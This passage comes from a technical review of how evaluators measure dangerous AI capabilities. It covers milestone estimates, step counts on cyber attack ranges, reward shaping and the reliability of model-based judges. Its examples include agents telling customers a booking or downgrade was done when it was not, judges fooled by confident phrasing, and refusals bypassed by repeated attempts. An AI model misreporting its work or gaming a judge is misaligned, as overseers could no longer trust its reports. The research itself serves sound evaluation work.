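The second approximation requires Bp to be small. With p = 0.001, four milestones and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 100 × 0.001^4, or one in ten billion. The second gives 0.1^4/24, or about four in a million, roughly 40,000 times higher. Both cases have the same success rate at every milestone, so the milestone tests can't show which case applies.

Many real tasks fall between a full reset and keeping all progress. If the agent can save its progress halfway, after the second of four milestones, the chance of success is about B²p^4/2, or five in a billion with the same numbers. An intruder who gets locked out after each mistake faces nearly a full reset. Someone practising on their own copy of a system can save it after every success, so they keep nearly all their progress.

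Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published result from Phuong and colleagues. On the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 times, the upper end of a 97.5% Bayesian interval. They made no claim about repeated attempts.

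The reanalysis calculates how many attempts an agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If each milestone has success rate p, the probability of forty failures in a row is (1 − p)^40. This falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so forty failures can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. With a full reset, they are enough evidence to meet the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, they are enough for only 10 attempts. Even an agent that never failed would need four attempts to complete the task.

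Adding test runs helps much more in one case than in the other. The table shows how many attempts meet the same 1% target if every test run fails. The figures for a full reset come from the simpler proof.

| Failed test runs at each of four milestones | Attempts allowed if failure resets progress | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
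| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

The analysis also shows how to allocate the test runs. Passing a stretch of m milestones without a failure takes about 1/p^m attempts. If p is 0.001, a single milestone takes about a thousand attempts and a stretch of three takes about a billion. An agent with a million attempts will therefore almost certainly pass the single milestone, so testing that milestone adds very little evidence about the overall risk. The evaluator should divide the runs equally among the three milestones of the longer stretch.

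### The assumption that the test runs don't check

These limits hold only if, at every point in a real series of attempts, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was in the tests from prepared states, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests don't check it. Their calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't skip milestones or reach the goal by another route, so the bias that Højmark and colleagues found affects it too.

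The assumption can fail when success at different milestones has a shared cause. For example, an agent might settle on a workable plan in only 1% of its campaigns, and pass both of a task's milestones when it has that plan but neither when it doesn't. A fresh run at either milestone then succeeds 1% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one in 10,000, but the agent completes the task in 1% of campaigns. Hundreds more runs from fresh prepared states would not correct this estimate, because no run follows one plan through both milestones.

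Learning from failure also breaks the assumption. In the cyber experiments described earlier, the most effective change was to rewrite the agent's prompt after each failed attempt, and the calculation excludes this kind of improvement. An evaluator who expects attackers to do this would have to run the milestone tests with the improved agent.

When some agents reach a milestone unaided, evaluators can check part of the assumption by comparing how often those agents reach the next milestone with how often agents do so from the prepared state. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these rates for security agents. Every run started from the beginning, and the paper gives the number that reached a key point and how many of those finished. In one task, the agent had to find a generated value, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value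 again. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed before it found the value but usually finished once it had. With a hint about which services used which protocol, 95.4% of runs found the value, compared with 65.5% with an uninformative message of the same length.

The same hint had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, for which finding the value no longer reliably predicted success. An evaluator who had checked a set of prepared states with the older model would have to check them again with the newer one. A search that changes the prompt or the agent program may require the same recheck for each new configuration. If no run reaches the milestone, the evaluator has nothing to compare the prepared state with.

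## Counting steps as a search score

Milestone tests need a prepared state for every milestone. An evaluator can avoid preparing these states by starting every run from the beginning and counting the steps it completes. If every configuration fails at a long attack, but one completes 15 steps and the others stop after two, the search can build on the one that completed 15. This works only if runs that complete more steps are also closer to success, which isn't always true.

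### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts steps in its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. The larger one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The agent starts with access to the network and has to carry out 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Its score is the share of steps it completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent learns only whether it has finished. So the step count can't guide an agent during a run, but an evaluator can use it to choose between configurations.

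AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models. With 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved scores by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with that budget, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

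The best single run among the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). But AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. By that estimate, the completed steps average about 16 minutes each and the remaining ten about 48 minutes. AISI's later pages put the whole attack at 20 hours. If the first 22 steps still take six hours, the run covered only 30% of the work.

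An evaluator can build such differences into the score by giving each step a weight:

score = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_32 c_32,

where c_i is 1 if the agent completed step i and 0 if it didn't, and the weights add up to 1. A plain count gives every step a weight of 1/32. The alternative is to weight each step by its share of the expert's time.

If the steps form a strict sequence, the weights can't change which of two runs scores higher, because the run that gets further has completed every step the other has. But they can change which agent has the higher average, and a search normally compares averages. For example, one agent might complete exactly 22 steps in every run, while another finishes the whole attack half the time and stops after step 8 otherwise. The first averages 22 steps and the second 20, so the agent that never succeeds scores higher on a plain count. Weighting the steps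 by expert time reverses the order, because the first agent then averages 6 hours and the second at least 7.

The time an expert needs for a task is a rough guide to how difficult a model will find it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that take people little time and easily completes others that people find hard. An evaluator could instead weight each step by how often earlier agents failed at it, but would need to update those weights for every new generation of models.

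### From partial runs to complete ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps over all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above the 16 for Opus 4.6. The 38% increase in average steps over Opus 4.6 doesn't reflect the fact that Opus 4.6 had never finished the task.

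OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the range within weeks. AISI at first reported that it did so in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and later gave the figure as 3 of 10. By then, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 runs. That version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

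Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with one from about 26% to 88%. This is another reason to count steps, since a failed run still adds information to the average, though the added precision helps only if the average measures the right thing.

*MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured both milestones and complete successes for 18 models on tasks in the video game Minecraft. The harder tasks had two to four parts, and the instructions left some of them for the agent to work out. On these tasks, Opus 4.6 reached 55% of the milestones but completed only 24% of the tasks. The same three models led on both measures, in the same order, but the rankings below them differed. GPT-5.4 ranked fourth on milestones but seventh on completed tasks. It reached more milestones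 than the older GPT-5.2 (43.4% to 40.9%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% to 9.8%). The gap in completed tasks is about a dozen out of some 550, so it may be due to chance.

The study also shows how easily a list of steps can contain mistakes. Model-based agents designed the tasks and wrote the milestone rules, testing them in the game as they went. Human reviewers still rejected 22% of the tasks, and 34% of those with four parts, for faults such as a milestone rule that didn't match the intended step.

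### When partial credit leaves the best strategy unchanged

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, have long added extra points for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra points are safe to add. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

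The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over two moves, the extra points add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] = γ²Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_0).

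The potential of the middle state cancels, and the same happens in longer runs. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the total for a run of T moves becomes

new total = original total + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The agent's strategy does not affect the starting state s_0, so the last term is the same for every strategy. The middle term disappears if the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It also disappears if every run ends in a state with potential zero. In both cases every strategy's expected total changes by the same amount, so the best strategy does not change.

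Ng and colleagues also proved that if the extra points for moves don't have this form, they make a worse strategy score highest in some tasks. A designer can rule that out only by knowing more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the best strategy unchanged.) Later researchers have extended the result, for example to potentials that change over time, but the guarantee is easy to lose. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how one group published a method for converting any extra reward into a potential-based one, and another group later showed that the conversion can change the best strategy.

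Suppose an agent can take one of two routes to a goal worth 10 points. The short route has two easy steps and then a final attempt that succeeds 30% of the time. The long route has eight easy steps and then a final attempt that succeeds 10% of the time. The potential equals the number of steps completed so far and drops to zero when the run ends, and γ is 1.

| Average total | Short route | Long route |
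|---|---|---|
| Success only | 3 | 1 |
| Success plus one point per step | 5 | 9 |
| Success plus potential-based points | 3 | 1 |

With one point per step, the long route scores higher even though it is only a third as likely to succeed. With potential-based points, an agent on the long route gains eight points along the way and loses all eight at the end. The number of steps completed depends on the run's history, not only on its current state, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds for history-dependent potentials.

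Points that an agent can collect repeatedly cause a worse problem. An agent that earns a point each time it logs in to a machine can gain points indefinitely by logging out and back in, without attempting the attack. With a potential, logging out takes away the points earned by logging in. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single moves within a loop may still earn positive points, but no strategy can raise its total by repeating the loop. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra points that weren't based on a potential. AISI's score avoids this problem because it is the share of 32 different steps that the agent completes.

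Counting steps still favors easy steps, because a run that stops after 22 steps keeps its credit for all 22. The term Φ(s_T) remains in the formula at the end of the run. The evaluator could take the points back when the run ends, as the theorem requires, but then every failed run would score zero again. A program that learns during the run can still benefit, because it gets the points as it goes, but a search that compares only final totals gets nothing from them.

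A compromise is to rank configurations by completion rate and use steps only to break ties. Adding a large bonus B for each completion has nearly the same effect. Two configurations can differ by at most 32 in average steps, so if their completion rates differ by d, the one with the higher rate ranks higher whenever B × d is greater than 32. For a difference of one percentage point, B must be more than 3,200. Either method protects the ranking once some runs succeed. Until then, the search depends entirely on the step count, and the theorem does not protect it.

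### Routes and skills that earn no points

A step count, like a milestone estimate, misses routes that the designer didn't list. If the designer expects the agent to steal a password from one server and use it on a second, an agent that breaks into the second directly gets no credit for the steps it skipped. A separate check of the final result will detect the success if the agent finishes the attack. If the agent stops halfway, the search may drop it in favour of one that followed the list and got less far.

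Checking the system's state instead of the agent's actions helps with some of these cases. For example, one of the Minecraft rules tests whether the agent has a certain item, regardless of how it got the item. This allows different ways of reaching a milestone but not a route that bypasses it. An evaluator can also credit all the earlier steps once the agent reaches a later one. If the agent's route includes none of the listed steps, someone has to read the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did. If 5% of low-scoring runs take such routes, a random sample of 59 low-scoring transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one.

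A difficult step early in the sequence can hide skill at the later ones. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. A few runs from a prepared state just beyond the difficult step would test the later skills directly. Starting from a prepared state would also help explain why an agent stalled. AISI points out that step counts alone don't show whether the agent lacked the technical skill for that step or couldn't keep a long plan going. If the agent passes the same step from a fresh start, it probably had the skill.

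### When the way to success looks like failure

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary search, call an objective deceptive if following it leads the search away from the solution. For example, a search that scores robots in a maze by how close they finish to the exit keeps those that run into a dead end just beside it and drops those that set off in the opposite direction, even if that is the only way out. In their experiments, a search that rewarded only new behaviour solved such a maze much more reliably than one that rewarded closeness to the exit.

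Something similar could happen in a cyber range. An agent that spends its first few million tokens mapping the network may have completed fewer steps by then than one that immediately tries a well-known attack. If the later steps require that mapping, a search that compares agents early will discard the better one.

Evaluators have good reason to compare configurations early, because complete runs are expensive. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so testing 100 configurations ten times each would cost about $85,000. The same tests with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, would cost around $1,200 at advertised prices, but that model didn't get as far.

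AISI's results include a mild case of misleading early scores. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled. An evaluator who had stopped all the runs at that point would have judged the two about equal. The opposite error, dropping a slow starter that would have done well, can't be seen in the results because the dropped configuration never finishes. To detect it, the evaluator has to give some low-scoring configurations the full budget, preferably ones that work in different ways.

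Even the full budget may be too small. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score y is still rising at the limit by comparing it with the score at half the tokens:

growth = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log10(2).

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth below 1 weak. If an agent averaged 15 of the 32 steps at 50 million tokens and 16 at 100 million, its growth would be about 10 points, well above that threshold. On The Last Ones, three of the five models they analysed were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to progress further, while the newer Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

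How much a larger token budget raises scores varies a lot between tests. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from a typical published limit of 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test whose typical limit was already as high as 16 million, increasing it to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

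### Failures that aren't inability

An agent can score low for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as refusing to carry out an attack, writing a command in the wrong format or running into a bug in the test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls such failures spurious in its elicitation guidelines and distinguishes them from real failures, which reflect what the model can't do. The distinction matters more for step counts than for scores on short tasks, because one spurious failure can end a long run. If an agent has a 2% chance of refusing at each step, it will refuse at some point in 48% of its runs at a 32-step attack.

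AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 runs by agents based on nine models, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The table lists its figures alongside one from McFadyen and colleagues and gives a way to detect each problem.

| What went wrong | How common it was | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused | 10% of one agent's attempts | Search the transcripts for refusals, then repeat those attempts |
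| The provider's filter stepped in | 30% of another agent's attempts | Count policy errors separately from failed attempts |
| The agent gave up | About 30% of messages from several agents on difficult tasks called the task unsolvable or similar | Search for such statements, then tell the agent to continue |
| The agent didn't use its tools | Two agents called a tool in fewer than half their turns, despite instructions to do so every time | Count tool calls per turn |
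| The agent ran out of tokens | 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, when agents learned whether each answer was right | Record why each run ended, and extend the ones that hit the limit |
| The test had a bug | No figure | Run a known solution through the test |

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand would take too long. AISI has published a seven-step procedure for analysing them with Inspect Scout, a free tool it developed with Meridian Labs.

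A suspicious message in a transcript doesn't prove that a failure was spurious. An agent that declares a task unsolvable may have stopped too soon or may have tried everything it knew. The evaluator can find out by removing the obstacle and running the agent again. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

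Leaving out the refused attempts takes less work but is less reliable. If an agent succeeds in 45% of all attempts and refuses 10%, its success rate on the rest is 0.45/0.90, or 50%. That is a fair estimate of its skill only if the refused tasks were about as difficult as the others. If the agent refuses mainly the hardest tasks, the estimate will be too high.

In a search, the evaluator also has to fix bugs and repeat refused attempts in the same way for every configuration. If only the leading configurations get these repairs, their lead will grow for reasons unrelated to skill, and the search will be even less likely to return to the ones it dropped.

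## Language models as judges of dangerous work

Flags and step counts work when a program can recognise success, but only experts can judge whether a written attack plan would work, and their time is expensive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, had two technical and two operational experts assess each plan independently, and some plans received one or two further assessments. The study needed 46 technical and 32 operational experts. Evaluators can't send every plan from a search to such a panel, so they often use a model-based judge instead.

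### What the judge reads and returns

The evaluator gives the judge the task and the work to grade, which may be a written answer or a record of an agent's actions. Many evaluators also provide a reference answer, a rubric or both.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, built a judge for customer-service agents. A program turns each run into text listing the agent's actions, tool results, the customer's replies, counts of steps and errors, and the final answer. It leaves out the final state of the company's database because the judge is meant to replace a check of that database. The judge returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason. If the program can't read the judge's reply, the run counts as a failure.

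Judges can also grade in smaller pieces. The one in *ClawTrack* (2026) scores every turn of an agent's record on four dimensions, such as whether the agent kept to its goal and whether it verified its results. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a method that compares an answer with a reference and gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. The judge does this twice, with the two texts in different orders, because judges tend to favour a text for its position. If the marks are S_1 and S_2, then

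score = (S_1/4 + S_2/4) / 2,

so marks of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

With a rubric, the judge usually marks each criterion separately. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, as in a weighted step count.

### A rubric that favours a useless recipe

Suppose a model has to write a bread recipe for beginners, and true success means someone who follows the recipe gets a loaf. The pass mark is 70 out of 100. One recipe is friendly, well organised and full of tips, but it calls for 700 g of water with 500 g of flour. That is about twice the usual amount of water, and it makes a batter. Another recipe is a baker's terse note with the right amounts.

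| Criterion | Weight | Friendly recipe | Terse recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all ingredients with amounts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Puts the steps in the right order | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gives times and temperatures | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Explains common mistakes | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Is clear and well organised | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The amounts make a workable dough | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 75 |

The judge has marked every criterion correctly, but the useless recipe still passes and ranks first, so a search would keep it. This happens because of the weights, which assign only 15 of the 100 points to whether the recipe works. If the judge had also overlooked the water, the friendly recipe would have scored 100.

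The evaluator can correct the weighting by multiplying the total by 1 if the dough is workable and by 0 if it isn't. The friendly recipe then scores 0, and the terse one still scores 75. But the score then depends on a single judgement that the judge may not be able to make. Any baker could check the amount of water, but a mistake in an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may go unnoticed until someone tries it.

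### How evaluators test a judge

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people on a sample of outputs. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading when one verdict is much more common. In the test by Quinn and colleagues, only 10 of 62 runs had succeeded, so a rule that marked every run as a failure would have been right 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero for that rule.

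Judges with similar agreement can also make very different errors. In *HYPERAGENTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a search for programs that could predict whether conferences would accept research papers. According to the search's log, one version was right about 63% of papers and a later one about 61%. The earlier version passed 38% of the accepted papers and 12% of the rejected ones, while the later version passed 64% and 42%. An evaluator who needs to find rare successes might prefer the later version, while one with little expert time to review passes might prefer the earlier one. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

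*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a language model's grades of legal answers with people's grades. The model agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It passed 85% of the answers that people called correct and 3.2% of those they called incorrect, so most of its errors came from being too strict. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

In the best results, language models agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well agents respond to a cyberattack, three model judges and a security expert graded work at 60 checkpoints. Their agreement was 0.94 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. *ClawTrack* reports a kappa of 0.85 between its judge and three experts on 50 turns, compared with 0.87 among the experts.

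Agreement was weaker on dangerous content. For *FUSE*, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 records for how well a model had defended itself against misuse, and 50 answers for how harmful they were. The judge's rankings correlated with the experts' average at 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. Its scores were higher than the experts' by 23.8 points for defence and 18.4 points for harm. A constant difference wouldn't change the ranking, but the difference in defence scores was largest for the records the experts considered least safe, which are the ones a search for unsafe behaviour is meant to find. The experts agreed with each other only moderately well, with kappas of about 0.7, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

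Experts may accept a score that they wouldn't have given, so the way evaluators ask for their opinion also matters. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts called 96% of the automatic grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the rank correlation between its scores and their own was only 0.54.

Small samples can make a judge look more reliable than it is. A reviewer for *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled cases. But the judge had graded each case three times, and in two of the 50 its three verdicts weren't all the same. If the sample had included the other verdict in both cases, agreement would have been 96%.

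Developing the judge can also inflate its agreement with human graders. *HelpBench* (2026) revised its judge's criteria until the correlation with human scores stopped rising, so some of that correlation may reflect fit to the particular answers used in those revisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a sample text in which a developer drops five questions because experts disagreed about them. Removing unclear questions is reasonable, but agreement on the rest doesn't show how the judge handles disputed cases. The standard calls for developers to disclose their graders' qualifications and affiliations, which at least helps readers assess the human side of the comparison.

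### Why agreement on a sample may not survive a search

A judge's false positive rate is an average over the failures in the sample, and the judge may be much worse on some kinds of failure than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven judge performance can bias an evaluation even without a search. When Quinn and colleagues gave their judge a generic rubric, it passed 2 of 36 failed runs on retail tasks (6%) and 7 of 16 on airline tasks (44%), or 17% overall. If a search moved toward runs like the airline ones, the false positive rate would more than double without any change to the judge.

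A search can also find errors in the judge that hardly appear in the sample. Suppose a judge wrongly passes any answer that ends in a certain confident phrase. If 1% of the failures in the sample end that way, the measured error rate is 1%. A search that finds the phrase will keep using it, and soon nearly all its failures will pass. To notice this, someone has to check a fresh sample of the outputs the search selected.

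Better models may cause a similar problem. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested two judges that agreed well with people overall (kappas of about 0.8) but were most lenient toward the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. An evaluator who had validated the judges on weaker models' answers might have expected fewer false passes.

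### Crediting attempts as achievements

An agent may report that it has completed a task when it hasn't, and a judge that relies on the report will pass the run. In one of the customer-service runs, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up. The agent told the customer that the flight was booked, and the judge with the generic rubric passed the run. In another, the agent described how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the downgrade.

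Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with a better rubric. Their judge first graded training runs whose real outcomes the researchers knew. A language model then read the cases the judge had got wrong, along with the real outcomes, and rewrote the rubric. The search kept a new version if it did at least as well as the best one so far on 26 other runs. After about 200 calls to the judge, the researchers tested the best rubric on 62 new runs. They used one small seven-billion-parameter model as both the agent and the judge.

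| Judge | Real successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rubric | 2 | 6 | 77% | 0.09 |
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 73% | 0.03 |
| Generic rubric with four graded examples | 3 | 17 | 61% | −0.02 |
| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 84% | 0 |

The generic rubric passed 11 runs, 9 of which were failures. The rewritten rubric passed 6 failures, which is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half as many. The difference is only three runs, and the overall difference between the two judges wasn't statistically significant. A judge that was stricter at random might have done as well, since failing three of the 11 runs at random would have had a 51% chance of picking only real failures.

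On a second benchmark, about online shopping, the judge passed 22 of 47 failures with the rewritten rubric and 23 with the generic one. The best evidence that the rewriting helped is that the judge's reasons for the three runs mostly identified the real problem, such as a change the agent never completed.

Quinn and colleagues argue that wrongly passing a failed run is much worse than wrongly failing a successful one, because the second error only requires another attempt. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a customer-service agent. But both rubrics missed 8 of the 10 real successes, and in a dangerous-capability test, such errors could lead the evaluator to conclude that the capability is absent.

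### Style, and flaws the judge can't find

*SecRespond* cites earlier research in which judges gave higher scores to longer or more structured answers. Quinn and colleagues likewise suggest that fluent writing misled their judge, but their figures support this only weakly. On airline tasks, the judge using the generic rubric passed 3 of 8 failures by the agent that wrote more elaborate messages and 4 of 8 by the plainer one. It also passed none of the failures among the longest runs. The samples are too small to rule out a preference for fluent writing, but they suggest that judges can give plain writing too much credit too.

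Technical errors are harder for a judge to catch, because finding a mistake may take nearly as much knowledge as doing the work correctly. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are often better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues tested judges on solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, giving them reference solutions and grading guidelines. A published judge gave the same grade as the experts 56% of the time, and a version improved by an automated search did so 60% of the time. The evaluator of a dangerous task may have no reference solution.

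### When code passes its tests but fails human review

Automated tests can also over-credit work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all of the project developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could adopt without further work.

Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, too few to show that passing is worthless. All four were rejected, but that is still compatible with a merge rate of up to 53% for code that passes. One of the four got the core of the task wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each submission, whereas the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task.

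METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) offers much stronger evidence. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, on tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%.

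After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written changes, and the true acceptance rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The tests rarely failed changes that maintainers would have accepted. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and accepted a change on only one of those tasks.

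How much this matters for dangerous tasks depends on why the maintainers rejected the code. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which would also matter to an attacker. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which an attacker wouldn't care about, so an evaluator who copied the maintainers' standard into a rubric for attack code would underestimate the danger. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR doesn't rule out that they could have passed with better prompting.

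### What makes a judge more accurate

A judge can compare the work with a reference solution, but a correct answer may look quite different from the reference. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. Such rejections would particularly hurt a search for dangerous capabilities, since the evaluator often hopes to find an unexpected method.

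If no reference answer exists, the judge can solve the task first and compare the work with its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* found that this made judges much better at catching wrong answers in subjects where they were competent. Judges tended to reject correct work when their own answers were wrong.

Splitting the grading into parts seems to help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first tested a single judge that gave an overall verdict on each proof, but its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels. The paper then replaced it with five judges, one for the final answer and four for different aspects of the reasoning. The five reached an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1). But that score comes from the 80 examples used for development, so the judges may do worse on new proofs.

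Judges can also use simpler marks. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the average F1 score was 0.72 to 0.76 when judges marked each criterion as met or unmet, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give half credit. Some of this gain comes simply from having fewer options, because even random marks agree more often with two options than with three. A search loses little from the simpler marks if the rubric has many criteria, since the total score can still rise gradually.

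Tools let a judge check claims instead of only reading them. A judge that could look up the customer's booking would have seen that the agent never made the downgrade. The fact-checking model in the persuasion experiments could search the web, and the agent that looked for vulnerabilities could run code, but the comparisons of these two systems with people don't show how much the tools added.

Several judges are better than one, but by less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

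n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For the ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

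The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors, so requiring both to pass an answer would still let many false passes through. The answers on which the judges disagreed were also harder for people to score, so an evaluator could send those answers to an expert.

### Investigator agents, which search for what a judge will pass

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used a judge's score as the direct objective of a search. They trained an investigator model to write prompts that lead a target model to show a given behaviour. A rubric describes the behaviour as a question for the judge and an expected answer. In one harmless example, the question is whether a response supports the false claim that matadors use red capes because the colour angers bulls, and the expected answer is "Yes".

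If R is the rubric question, a the expected answer and y the target's response, the reward is

log p(a | R, y),

where p is the probability that the judge gives the answer a. The search works in two stages. The first trains a model to write responses that the judge would score highly. The second trains the investigator to write prompts that make the target likely to give those responses. In both stages the model produces several candidates and learns to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

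When the goal was to make the target produce an exact sentence, the investigator often learned to tell the target to repeat that sentence. This satisfies the objective but reveals little about the target. Li and colleagues responded by training further versions with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written, which produced more varied strategies.

The test of the rubric method covered false beliefs and behaviours from a psychiatric manual. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each rubric and succeeded if the judge decided that at least one had worked. It succeeded on 85% of the false-belief rubrics and 81% of the psychiatric ones. A simpler investigator, trained only on examples, had already reached 82% and 76%.

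Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, was both the target and the judge in these tests, so the judge might share the false beliefs it was supposed to detect. Some successes are also ambiguous. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account by someone who had been bitten, and the target continued in the same style, describing the transformation. The rubric counts this as a false belief, but the target may just have been continuing a story.

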